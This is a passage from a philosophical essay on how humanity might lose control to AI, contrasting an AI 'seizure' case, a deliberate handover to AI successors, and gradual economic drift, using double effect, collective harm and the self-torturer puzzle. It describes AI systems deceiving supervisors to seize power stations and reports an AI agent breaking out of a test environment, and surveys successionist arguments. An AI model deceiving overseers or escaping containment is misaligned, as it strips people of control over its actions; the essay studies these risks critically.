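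The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose proposal Woollard also discusses, thinks we can avoid the gap by keeping the power to adjust machines and switch them off. A machine supervised this way is more like a junior member of a team, and its human supervisors can answer for what it does. In the seizure case, the AI systems took this power away by deceiving people. Their makers could still be responsible for releasing systems they couldn't reliably check or control, as the owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for leaving the gate open.

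Nyholm's condition could hold for every machine in the drift case, at least in the early decades. Each firm can switch off its own system, and each government department can go back to human staff. But a firm that switched off its system would lose business to its rivals, and nobody can switch off all the systems at once. People could therefore be responsible for what each machine does while nobody controls the machines' combined effect.

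## Does it matter that replacement is intended?

In the decision case, the officials wanted AI successors to take humanity's place and passed laws to bring that about. The firms and departments in the drift case weakened human influence just as much, but they only wanted cheaper accounts and quicker permits. Many people would hold this difference against the officials, even though the officials meant well. The best-known attempt to explain why is the doctrine of double effect, the claim that intending harm is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect.

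### The doctrine of double effect

Thomas Aquinas reasoned this way in the thirteenth century to defend killing in self-defence. He thought a man could use force that kills his attacker if he aims to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Later Catholic writers developed the idea into four conditions for an act with both a good effect and a bad one:

1. The act itself is good, or at least morally neutral.
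2. The agent intends only the good effect.
3. The bad effect is not her means of achieving the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

Many also require her to do what she reasonably can to limit the harm.

The usual example compares two bombers. One destroys a weapons factory, knowing that the blast will kill 100 nearby civilians. The other kills 100 civilians to frighten the rest into surrender. The first bomber may meet all four conditions, but the second fails the third condition because his plan depends on the deaths.

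A firm in the drift case that buys accounting software easily meets the first three conditions. The fourth is harder to meet because it requires an adequate reason for causing harm, even harm that nobody intends. Saving money on accounting is a poor reason for humanity to lose control of the world, though it may be a good enough reason for one firm's tiny contribution to that loss.

Warren Quinn, whose account of doing and allowing came up earlier, published a companion paper on double effect in 1989. He thinks the important question is how the victims figure in the agent's plan. In one of his examples, a new and deadly disease breaks out and doctors have too few supplies to treat everyone. They might treat the patients who are easiest to cure and leave the others to die, or they might leave those others untreated to study how the disease develops. Most people find the experiment much harder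 to justify. The doctors who ration supplies gain nothing from the untreated patients and would be glad if they recovered, while the experimenters need them to stay ill.

Quinn calls this kind of use *opportunistic*, because the agent profits from the victim's presence. Harm is *eliminative* when the victim is in the way and the agent wants to remove him. Quinn thinks eliminative harm is somewhat easier to justify, since the agent would have done just as well if the victim had never been there. Side effects are easier still, because the agent has no plans for the victims at all. Quinn explains these differences by arguing that people have a right not to serve other people's purposes without agreeing to it.

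The decision case looks mostly eliminative, because successors need land and energy that humans are using. The officials treat people rather as a developer treats tenants it wants out of a building. The developer offers generous terms and threatens nobody, but its plan requires the tenants to leave.

The officials in the decision case wanted humans replaced, since they encouraged small families as part of the plan. They might answer that they were only rationing, like the doctors who treated the easiest cases. Suppose, though, that the successors had found plenty of energy elsewhere and flourished, while human families went back to having three children each. Officials who cared only about the successors' lives would have been pleased, but these officials would have regarded the larger families as a setback and tried harder to discourage them.

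In the seizure case, the AI systems used people as well as removing them. They needed their supervisors' trust to gain control of the power stations and factories, and they got it by lying. On Quinn's account, the seizure is therefore the hardest of the three histories to justify, followed by the decision and then drift, if the harm and the benefits are the same in each.

### What exactly did the officials intend?

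People can often describe their intentions narrowly enough to leave out the harm. Foot imagined cave explorers trapped by rising water because a fat man is stuck in the only exit. They could blow him up with dynamite, and they might say that they intend only to clear the exit and that his death is a side effect. Foot found this absurd, because blowing him up is too close to killing him for anyone to intend one without the other. But there is no agreed way to measure closeness. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that even the terror bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war is over, so his plan would still work if they all came back to life afterwards.

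The officials could try the same defence, saying that they intended the successors to hold 99 per cent of the world's resources but did not intend humans to hold only 1 per cent. This defence fails because these are two descriptions of one arrangement. The fall in the human population is different, because successors could own nearly everything while billions of humans lived on the rest. To know whether the officials intended the fall, we have to look at what they did about it, such as their campaign for small families.

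Quinn avoids much of the difficulty by asking whether the agent intends to involve the victims, whether or not he intends to harm them. The terror bomber does intend his bombs to hit civilians. But this test may rule out some permissible acts. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's variant of the trolley case, the side track loops back to the five people, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits the one person and stops. Many people still think the bystander may divert it, although she now needs that person to be there.

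T. M. Scanlon, in his 2008 book *Moral Dimensions*, doubts that intention bears directly on permissibility. He builds on Thomson's argument about a leader who asks his advisers whether he may order a bombing raid. It would be strange for them to reply that it depends on his intention. He needs to know what the bombs will hit, what this will achieve and who will die, and he can't learn that by examining his intentions. Scanlon thinks terror bombing is wrong because frightening a population doesn't justify killing civilians, whereas destroying a weapons factory sometimes does. Intention still matters to blame, because it shows what a person treats as a good reason.

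Suppose two officials vote for the same law transferring resources to AI successors. One hopes the successors will have happy lives, and the other despises humans and wants them gone. It would be odd if it were permissible for only one of them to support the law. Similarly, suppose a manager dismisses 200 claims handlers to save money, then reads an essay in favour of successionism and starts to hope that redundancies like these will hasten the end of human control. Her colleagues have reason to think worse of her, but her new hope doesn't make the dismissals any less permissible.

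This seems right about a single act, but a transition that lasts a century involves many, and intention affects which ones come next. If birth rates recover, an official who wants humans replaced will offer couples more money to stay childless, and if parliament wavers, he may try to make the transfer irreversible. An official who merely foresees replacement has no reason to do either. Scanlon accepts that intentions matter as evidence of what people will do. On his view, citizens therefore have reason to fear a planned replacement more than an unplanned one of the same size. However, planners can also call off their plan, which nobody can do in the drift case.

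### A willing last generation

A soldier may throw himself on a grenade to save his comrades, but he may not throw one of them on it. Either way, one person dies and the others live. Quinn's explanation fits this case well, since the volunteer has freely made the rescue his own purpose. People may even make bad bargains on their own behalf. A woman may spend a year of her own savings, though not her neighbour's, to give a stranger a week's holiday.

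If every living person wanted to make way for AI successors, the officials would be helping them to make a sacrifice of this sort. Kant, who thought that people had duties to themselves, might still have objected, but nobody alive could complain that others had sacrificed her. (Whether people not yet born could complain is a separate question.)

An outvoted minority could complain. Suppose 95 per cent of 8 billion people agree to the handover. The other 5 per cent are 400 million people, five times the whole human population in 2150. The majority may give away its own money and decline to have children. But it can't give up its share of political control without giving up the minority's too, because a country has one army and one body of law.

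Majorities bind minorities on very serious matters, including taxes and wars. But people who lose a vote on taxes can campaign and perhaps win the next one, which is a large part of why they can reasonably be asked to accept defeat. People who lose a vote to permanently end human control would not have that chance. Even if the vote were unanimous, we would still need to know what makes consent valid.

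A fairer plan would let the willing give up what is theirs and leave the unwilling with their own land and government. This would respect the minority at first. But people who gave away only their own property could still make others less secure. If successors held 95 per cent of everything, the holdouts would depend on the successors' goodwill, much as a small country depends on the goodwill of a very powerful neighbour.

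### Could enough happy successors justify it?

The officials might admit that they sacrificed people without their agreement but argue that the benefits were large enough to justify it. Many deontologists would take this defence seriously. According to *threshold deontology*, a constraint holds even when breaking it would do somewhat more good, but gives way when enough is at stake. A threshold deontologist might forbid killing one person to save five but permit killing one to save a million. Michael Moore compares a constraint to a dam, which holds back water until the level rises too high. Larry Alexander objects that any particular threshold looks arbitrary. If the threshold were 1,000 lives, for example, it would be wrong to kill one person to save 999 but not to save 1,000. Defenders can reply that many real distinctions lack precise boundaries.

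The threshold also depends on how serious the wrong is. Most people would tell a lie to save a single life, for example. Nobody kills anyone in the matched cases, so the benefits needed to justify taking away people's control may be smaller than those needed to justify killing them.

In the decision case, however, the benefit is that the successors come to exist, and no lives are saved. If a scientist could found a colony of a million happy people, none of whom would otherwise exist, by killing one healthy man, most people would forbid it. That includes many who would let her kill him to stop a plague about to kill a million. One explanation is that each plague victim has a claim on her help because they would lose their life without it, whereas nobody loses anything if she never founds the colony. On this explanation, no number of successors could meet the threshold.

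Someone might prefer to say that creating a happy life counts, but for less than saving one. In that case, the number of successors needed to justify the sacrifice is:

N = T × H / d

Here *H* is the number of people sacrificed, *T* is the number of lives one would have to save to justify sacrificing each of them, and *d* is the value of creating a life as a fraction of the value of saving one. If *H* is 8 billion, *T* is 1,000 (an invented figure), and *d* is one hundredth, then *N* is 800 trillion. That number is huge, but perhaps achievable for minds that run on computers. As long as *d* is above zero and doesn't shrink as the numbers grow, some population of successors will be large enough.

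The officials' critics often want to count the billions of humans who are never born as a great loss. They can do this and still set *d* at zero, though it may seem that if the lives of possible successors count for nothing, the lives of those humans must count for nothing too. The critics can say that happy lives make the world better, but that this kind of improvement never justifies sacrificing people who already exist. The same principle would forbid the officials to force anyone to have children to keep humanity going.

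Even if created lives do count, the officials may be counting too many of them. Most deontologists would let someone break a constraint only if she had no milder way to get the benefit. If successors could spread through the galaxy while humans kept control of the Earth, nearly all of them could exist without sacrificing anyone. The officials should then count only the *additional* successors who could live on the resources that humans would have kept. Suppose the successors would eventually number 100 billion billion, and humans needed a billionth of the resources, the upper limit that Greenblatt suggested for keeping them alive. Leaving humans that share would mean 100 billion fewer successors, or about 12 for each of the 8 billion people. That is far below a threshold of 1,000, even if creating a life is as good as saving one. The officials have a better case while everyone is confined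 to the Earth, since humans and successors would then compete for the same land and power.

### What successionists want

Some people want AI to replace humanity. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises events about a "worthy successor", and on his podcast, *The Trajectory*, he asks guests which posthuman minds deserve to steer the future. A Wired report, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, describes a gathering of about 100 people in San Francisco. Faggella told them that the goal of advanced AI should be an intelligence so wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. He wrote in the invitation that the event was "very much focused on posthuman transition", rather than on AI that remains humanity's tool forever.

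He held another symposium in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that he argued there that the capacity for experience may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch carrying its flame. If AI could carry the flame further, and have kinds of bliss we can't imagine, he said, perhaps we should let it. He thought it would be silly to tie our moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes". The audience applauded loudly. It included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, though attending doesn't prove agreement. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, came to argue that AI should be a tool for human flourishing.

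People at the New York event wanted different things. A researcher from a large AI company told the Vox reporter that it would be all right if humans didn't survive, because AI systems learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. He seems to accept human extinction as a side effect rather than a goal. A biologist wanted people to merge with AI and then let it direct its own evolution, and he expected only a select group to make it through. He was apparently willing to let others be harmed by a transition he found exciting, so his plan resembles the outvoted minority's case more than the soldier's.

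Other successionists present replacement as something that will happen anyway. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement, believes that the universe tends towards greater intelligence and that people should help it along. He has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Expecting replacement to happen anyway doesn't make it any less intended, just as a poisoner who hastens a death still intends it even though everyone dies eventually.

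Faggella doesn't want just any AI to take over. In July 2026, he supported employees of AI companies who called for ways to slow development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes him warning against the extreme of releasing "uncontrollable AGI into the world in all directions". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what human minds can.) Because he cares which AI takes over, he has a reason for caution that someone who cares only about profit would lack.

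In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, offers an explanation of why such views spread. He starts from the discomfort of people who build AI. They keep building it despite knowing the arguments that it could be disastrous, and they want to think of themselves as good. They may also feel sad that human skills are becoming obsolete, dread a catastrophe, and fear being on the wrong side of history. Many have learned to expect technology to make life better. A belief that eases all these tensions at once will tend to catch on whether or not it is true. Successionism does this well because it lets builders believe that they are heroes, that history is with them, and that the future will be good.

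Some people already think of humans as cruel apes who deserve no better than replacement. Others extend the fight against racism to a supposed prejudice against digital minds, or call AI systems our children, as the roboticist Hans Moravec did when he wrote of "mind children". Kulveit adds that AI systems can now spread these ideas themselves. A chatbot that claims to be conscious may persuade its users to protect it and pass its message on, although developers usually train their chatbots to make more modest claims.

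Kulveit believes successionism is false and dangerous, but he says he is explaining its spread, not refuting it. His explanation can't show that it is false, because comfortable beliefs are sometimes true, and people also have an obvious motive to believe that humans are irreplaceable. If he is right, though, some people start building AI for money, curiosity or status and only later adopt the aim of replacing humanity, because it makes their work look noble. Drift could then turn into something like the decision case without any change in what people do from day to day. The difference would show only if the drift began to slow and people who had come to welcome it acted to keep it going.

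In an appendix, Kulveit argues that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so succession would mostly require force or trickery. His own theory suggests that people could also slowly come to want it, though he would presumably distrust a desire that spread because it was soothing. He allows that a much wiser humanity might one day choose a handover after long reflection, but he thinks successionists slide from this modest claim to the much bolder one that whatever succession we are likely to get would be good.

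### Successors as a fallback

Someone can want AI successors without wanting humans to die out. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them. But climate change or an incurable virus might make extinction unavoidable. If that threat developed slowly enough, people could prepare artificial heirs to carry on what was best in humanity, possibly humanoid robots that learn by imitating us. People would disagree about which human qualities to pass on, so Lavazza and Vilaça suggest letting an algorithm choose.

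In Quinn's terms, this plan has no victims. If someone found a cure for the virus at the last minute, the people who had built the robots would be overjoyed, and the cure would not frustrate any of their aims. They are like parents who write a will in case they die young. Shiller also wants a gentle end for humanity, but he would go ahead with replacement even if humans could survive.

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler calls the proposal a kind of insurance policy and worries that it accepts extinction too quickly. The money and effort might do more good if spent on preventing the disaster. Erler grants that having no plan for the worst case could be irresponsible. But as with ordinary insurance, a good fallback could make people less careful. A government that believed AI successors were ready might try a little less hard to save its citizens.

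The policy is also least reliable when the threat is AI itself. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of artificial successors might stop a rogue superintelligence. Erler replies that anyone who could build such a network would already have solved the problem of AI safety, so the network could presumably save the humans as well. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the rogue system might count as a successor of sorts, since humans made it and it would retain much of what they had done. Erler doubts this, because a system built purely as a tool, such as one that gave everyone cancer to find a cure faster, would have few of the qualities anyone hoped to preserve.

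Much depends on whether the successors are conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça would accept successors that were rational but felt nothing. Erler asks how many of us would want extra years as a sleepwalker, even one who wrote great novels that nobody would consciously read. Few of us would, which suggests that a world of brilliant but unconscious machines would preserve little of what Lavazza and Vilaça want to save.

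### Drift after the warnings

The people in the drift case didn't intend to lose control, but real people have now heard many warnings that they might. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that if humans were no longer the fittest species, "we may go away", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. In 2023 he signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

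Henry Sidgwick proposed counting every foreseen consequence of an act as intended. This would abolish the distinction between the two bombers, since both know that civilians will die. English courts don't go as far, but they let a jury find that a defendant intended a death if he knew his act was virtually certain to cause it. Nobody knows that AI will leave humans powerless, and researchers such as Davidson think the gradual route is fairly unlikely to do so. So foreseeing the risk doesn't count as intending the outcome, even by the courts' standard.

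Several degrees of fault lie between intending a harm and causing it by accident. A ferry captain who blows up his ship for the insurance money, with passengers aboard, doesn't aim to kill them but knows he will. A captain is *reckless* if he knows the hull may fail, because an engineer has warned him, and sails anyway without a good enough reason. He is *negligent* if the risk never occurs to him but should have, because any competent captain would have had the hull inspected. If a sound ship strikes an uncharted rock, it is an accident.

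AI companies can no longer claim to be unaware of the risk, because their own employees have warned them. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about AI that automates AI research. They see "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They write that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the whole field. The signers include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whose comment Mowshowitz reproduces, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought that failing to plan for one would be "negligent". Someone who sees the need for a plan and still doesn't make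 one is closer to reckless than negligent.

In a September statement, state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws urged the companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe from "their rush to build" (New York State Assembly, 2026). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same month. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he accuses both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

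Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered some of this on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes their central promise that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. But Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

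With this promise, Altman and Brockman reject the decision case outright and make it harder for OpenAI to treat a later loss of control as unforeseeable. They also recognize that people could lose control without any hostile AI. They write that a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

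Whether the companies are reckless depends on whether they have a good enough reason to run the risk. Their usual reasons are that AI will do great good, and that if a careful company stops, a careless one will take the lead. The second would be a strong excuse if a company that slowed down alone would achieve nothing or ruin itself, but two companies have recently slowed down. In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time after one of its AI agents broke out of a test environment. The company says this set it back against its rivals, as Constantin reports. Anthropic delayed work on its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. These steps show that the companies aren't simply ignoring the danger, and that a company can slow down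 a little without waiting for its rivals, which weakens the excuse for doing nothing. Six weeks is still a small precaution against a loss that might be permanent, and most of the people exposed to the risk never agreed to take it.

The employees' letter is mainly about AI that improves too quickly for anyone to control. It is a clear warning about something like the seizure case, and a less direct one about an economy that slowly stops needing people. Kulveit and colleagues warned about such an economy in 2025, but an insurance manager has probably never read their paper. If she never wonders where automation is leading, calling her negligent seems harsh, since few competent managers think about that. If she has read the paper and automates anyway, she knows about the risk, but her 200 dismissals add almost nothing to it, so she can reasonably doubt that stopping would make a difference.

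## Can many acceptable steps add up to a wrong?

Every participant in the drift case can make the insurance manager's excuse. If 10,000 firms each dismiss 200 people, 2 million people lose their wages and bargaining power, yet each manager can truthfully say that she accounted for only one ten-thousandth of the loss. Philosophers call this a *collective harm*, meaning harm that many acts produce together although none seems to make a difference by itself.

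Gradual change also raises a puzzle that doesn't depend on how many people are involved. A single ruler who made every decision about AI could still give up control through a long series of bargains that each looked worth taking. Perfect cooperation would solve the managers' problem but not this one, so it helps to consider them separately.

### The harmless torturers

David Edmonds imagines walking at night across a garden lawn where a sign asks visitors to keep off the grass. Nobody will see him, and one person's footsteps will make no perceptible difference, so he asks what harm he would cause. He uses this example to introduce a much darker one from Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*.

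In a thought experiment, each of 1,000 torturers has his own victim. He turns a dial up by 1,000 notches, and although the victim can't feel the difference between one notch and the next, he ends up in agony. The torturers then change their routine. Each now presses a button that turns up all 1,000 dials by one notch. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

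Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, sets out how the torturers might defend themselves. Nobody can tell one notch from the next, so one more notch leaves the victim no worse off. An act guaranteed to leave the victim no worse off is permissible if nothing else is at stake. On this argument, every torturer acts permissibly, even though 1,000 people are in agony.

Hardly anyone accepts this conclusion. As the writer Julian Sanchez explains, Parfit thought the torturers act no less wrongly under the new routine than under the old one. We should ask both whether each act does harm by itself and whether it belongs to a pattern that does harm. This test gives the right verdict on the torturers, but it doesn't tell the manager what she would achieve by choosing differently if her own choice really changes nothing.

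### The chance of making a difference

Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that one person's act might change something. His main example is a shopper deciding whether to buy a factory-farmed chicken. The butcher orders another crate of 25 only after selling about 25, so the shopper has roughly a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more birds. The expected harm is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher replaced each bird he sold. If that suffering outweighs the pleasure of the meal, she shouldn't buy the chicken.

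Strictly, what matters is the day's total. If the butcher sells 67 chickens, no shopper makes a difference, not even the one who bought the fiftieth, because the next customer would have taken her place. But she doesn't know the total when she reaches the counter, so her chance is still 1 in 25. In general, if *n* similar acts together do good worth *g* and harm worth *B*, the expected value of each is:

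(g − B) / n

This is negative whenever the acts do more harm than good overall.

Suppose a bank employs one human adviser for every 500 customers who want to talk to a person. A customer who switches to the chatbot has about a 1 in 500 chance of causing an adviser to lose his job. Kagan's reasoning shows that she should weigh one five-hundredth of a job against her convenience, but not that she must keep talking to people.

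The torturers are a harder case for Kagan because their machine has no obvious trigger, but he argues that it must have one. If we ask the victim whether he is in pain, he will say "no" at level 0 and "yes" at level 1,000. If no level felt different from the one before, he would still say "no" at level 1,000. So at least one level must feel different from the one before, even if he would notice this only by comparing both with no pain at all. Each torturer therefore risks being the one who makes the pain worse.

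Critics such as the philosopher Julia Nefsky object that arguments like Kagan's depend on disputed assumptions about vague boundaries and about how reliably people report their own sensations. There may be no exact point where mild pain becomes serious, just as there is no exact point where a few grains of sand become a heap. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) thinks Nefsky has found serious gaps in Kagan's argument but hasn't shown that his conclusion is wrong.

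Elga's argument against the torturers avoids these disputes. In it, two bags each hold 1,000 numbered balls, 0 to 999 in the first and 1 to 1,000 in the second. Someone will draw a ball at random from one of them and set the machine to that number. We can turn the first bag into the second by replacing every ball with the next number up. If one more notch never leaves the victim worse off, then this replacement leaves him no worse off whichever ball is drawn, and it should be permissible to use the second bag. But the only difference between the bags is that the second contains a 1,000 where the first contains a 0, so the victim would be mad to choose the second. The torturers therefore can't be right both that a notch never makes him worse off and that acts of that kind are always permissible.

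This is a very strong reply to someone who says that tiny steps can't matter at all. It doesn't answer the more modest excuse, which Elga sets aside, that the chance of mattering is too small to bother about. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, reports that Nefsky makes this point too. Even if every collective harm has thresholds, an expected-value calculation may favour the harmful act. Depending on how supply chains work, for example, one purchase may have much less than an average chance of affecting the farm. Similarly, the first firm to automate its claims department may know that society is nowhere near losing control, so its expected contribution to that loss could be far below the average.

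### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky thinks it was a mistake to look for a difference. In another of Parfit's examples, 10,000 people are suffering from thirst in a desert, and 10,000 others can each pour a pint of water into a cart that will supply them. One pint gives each thirsty person an extra drop, too little to feel. Nefsky argues that adding a pint can still help. It helps as long as, when someone pours it in, the thirsty people might go on suffering partly because too few people gave water, and might instead get relief partly because enough people did.

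Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, distinguishes causal contributions that make progress from those that are superfluous. If people bail out a sinking ship with buckets when automatic pumps are certain to start just in time, their bailing removes the water but doesn't help.

On this view, a manager who keeps her staff may help to preserve human influence, even if her choice alone doesn't save it, provided the outcome is still open. Refusing to replace staff could help in the early decades of the drift case, when enough firms, voters and officials could still have changed course, but not by 2150.

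In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) uses the same idea against the view that membership of a harmful or helpful group is reason enough. If adding my pint of water for the thirsty men is useless, it is hard to see why it counts as doing my part. I could express solidarity with them just as well by keeping my water and holding up a banner. Similarly, a man who pays a human accountant only to show support for human workers might show it just as well by using the software and writing to a newspaper.

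Asker argues that Nefsky's account of helping fails the tests she sets for rival answers. One test is that the reason to act must be strong enough to outweigh a minor inconvenience. This is a serious worry for the drift case, where people adopt AI largely for convenience and modest savings. If refusing would help without making a difference, nobody can say how much convenience or money a person should give up to refuse. Kagan's approach at least offers a way to calculate this.

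### One person and a dial

Warren Quinn devised the best-known puzzle about one person making a series of choices. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never turn it down.

He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so turning the dial from 0 to 1, or from 500 to 501, gives him $10,000 with no pain that he can notice. But White (2017) describes him as being in so much pain by 1,000 that he would return all $10 million to switch the device off. His preferences are circular, because he prefers each setting to the one before it but also prefers the first to the last.

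A simple reply is that the self-torturer has miscalculated. If the total pain is worse than the total money is good, then some of the steps must have harmed him more than the money benefited him, whether or not he could feel it. This is close to Kagan's treatment of the torturers. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, object that this reply would make sensible choices irrational. They imagine a man called Barry whose bad back hurts as much as one of the self-torturer's higher settings. Scientists offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make his back imperceptibly worse, and they will never offer him another. Surely he may take it. The self-torturer's choice at the same level of pain looks identical, so if he does something irrational, the fault can't lie in the step alone.

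The puzzle also involves more than a trick with the word "pain", which sets it apart from the paradox of the heap. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, points out that the heap paradox needs a separate assumption that one grain never matters. In Quinn's story, the preference for each next setting follows from the facts that the man wants money and can't feel the change.

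Quinn's remedy is to look at the whole series, choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. In the University of Reading's *Why long-term climate choices are hard to make* (2026), the philosopher Luke Elson says he would accept £50,000 for an occasional ache in his arm. He admits that £40,000 or £60,000 would be just as reasonable, and compares this with aiming for eight hours' sleep when seven hours and 55 minutes would do.

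The difficulty comes when he reaches his chosen setting, because the next £10,000 is as attractive as the last and he knows that the number he picked was partly arbitrary. Quinn answers that a reasonable plan still binds someone if nothing unforeseen has happened since they made it. Critics may wonder why the plan should bind him when he has a better offer than it allows him to take, even though he has learned nothing new.

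Tenenbaum and Raffman think the self-torturer doesn't need a special rule about plans. Avoiding serious pain is a vague aim, like writing a book. An author could skip any particular hour's work and still finish, but if she skips every hour she won't have a book, even though she didn't fail in any single hour. In the same way, the self-torturer must stop before the pain becomes unbearable, though no particular setting is the one where he must stop. This describes what goes wrong better than Quinn's account does, but Quinn's account is more useful as advice, because someone who knows only that he must stop somewhere can always put it off.

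### Two per cent a year

The drift case combines both puzzles, but a simplified version shows the second more clearly. Suppose each year's adoption of AI raises people's incomes by 3 per cent and cuts the human share of control by 2 per cent of what remains. After *t* years, incomes have grown by a factor of 1.03ᵗ and the human share is 0.98ᵗ.

| Years | Income (start = 1) | Human share of control |
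|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 50 | 4.4 | 36% |
| 100 | 19 | 13% |
| 200 | 369 | 2% |

(Control isn't something we can measure like voltage, and the rates are invented. To reach the 1 per cent of the drift case by 2150, starting now, the share would have to fall by about 3.6 per cent a year.)

It is hard to say which year contained the wrong. Humans lost the most control in the first year, 2 percentage points, but they kept 98 per cent and their pay rose. Their share fell below half in the thirty-fifth year, but that need not be decisive, because shareholders with 30 per cent of a company can often run it if the other owners are divided. In the hundredth year, humans lost less than a third of a point.

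Perhaps no single year made people worse off. If people would trade control for income on the same proportional terms at every level, we could measure how well off they are by multiplying their control by their income. Each year would then be a gain of about 0.9 per cent, and after 200 years people would be six and a half times better off with 2 per cent of control than they were with all of it. Barnett might accept something like this. The puzzle arises only for someone who thinks that no amount of money makes up for having less than a certain level of control, as the self-torturer thinks about pain above a certain level.

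One such level is the point where people can no longer reverse what they have done. If there is an exact point, the disaster happened in one particular year, although nobody could have known which. Suppose it was equally likely to fall in any of the 200 years. Then each year people accepted a half per cent chance of losing control for good in exchange for a 3 per cent rise in income. Many people would take that bet once, but after 50 years of taking it, there is a one in four chance that they have already passed the point.

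If the boundary is vague, Tenenbaum and Raffman's account fits better, and asking in which year the wrong happened is like asking which missed hour left the author without a book. On both versions, people can still object that nobody set a limit for 200 years. A parliament could have decided at the outset to pause when the human share fell below 60 per cent, which would have happened in the twenty-sixth year. It could just as reasonably have chosen 70 or 50 per cent.

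Keeping to the limit would be harder for a society than for the self-torturer. He remembers choosing his stopping point and will feel the pain himself. Many voters in the twenty-sixth year were children when parliament chose 60 per cent, and they may ask why they should give up a rise to keep to a limit their parents' generation chose.

Later generations are more like the amnesiac self-torturer, a second character in Tenenbaum and Raffman's paper. At each setting he has forgotten the earlier ones, thinks his pain comes from an accident and expects no further offers. He seems to act reasonably every time, even though he ends up in agony. People in the 120th year of the example have never known a world that humans mostly ran. They see their share slip from 9.0 to 8.9 per cent while their incomes rise. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such growth may hide the loss. Unlike the amnesiac, though,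 later generations can learn about the earlier steps from archives and statistics, provided someone keeps the figures and others read them.

A country that gradually replaces human workers with AI may also be unable to reverse the change. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in human skills once they think AI will soon take over a task. A country that wanted human tax inspectors again after 40 years would have nobody left to train them.

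### Who is responsible when no single act is wrong?

Even if each firm, voter and official in the drift case acted permissibly, we might still think that somebody should have stopped the drift. Philosophers have given different answers about who that should have been.

In 1970, Virginia Held considered groups with no organisation. In her example, three strangers come across a man trapped under a collapsed building. None of them can free him alone, they disagree about how to do it together, and he dies while they argue. None of them is at fault for failing to free him alone, but Held thinks they can still be responsible for not forming a group that could decide how to act.

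This duty to organise is the most promising answer to the manager who says that she can't change anything alone. But Held's strangers can see the trapped man, talk to one another and quickly agree, while billions of people can't hold a meeting and don't agree that anyone is trapped. The duty is stronger for groups that can already organise, such as trade associations, unions and political parties. When AI company employees called in July for an international effort to pace AI development, they were doing roughly what Held asks for.

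In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group, such as a company or a parliament, can be an agent in its own right, with judgements that differ from those of its members. Suppose an insurer's three directors agree to automate only if the software is reliable, the displaced staff will find other work, and customers won't mind. They vote on each condition separately.

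| | Reliable? | Staff will find work? | Customers won't mind? | Automate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the company automates, although every director thinks it shouldn't. If we could blame only individuals, we might find nobody to blame. List and Pettit hold the company itself responsible, because it faced a morally important choice, could weigh the evidence and controlled what it did. They don't think this excuses the directors for their own part.

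Their account covers insurers, AI companies and legislatures, which together take many of the important steps in the drift case. It doesn't cover the insurance market or humanity as a whole. Neither has a procedure for deciding what it believes, so neither can be responsible for the result in the way a company can.

Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility for Justice*, published posthumously in 2011, starts from a case in which many acceptable acts add up to a wrong. Sandy, a single mother, has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. She can't find another she can afford near her job and faces homelessness. The developer, the landlords and the letting agents all follow the rules, and some of them are kind to her. Young calls this *structural injustice*, in which ordinary, accepted behaviour combines to put whole groups of people at risk of domination or deprivation.

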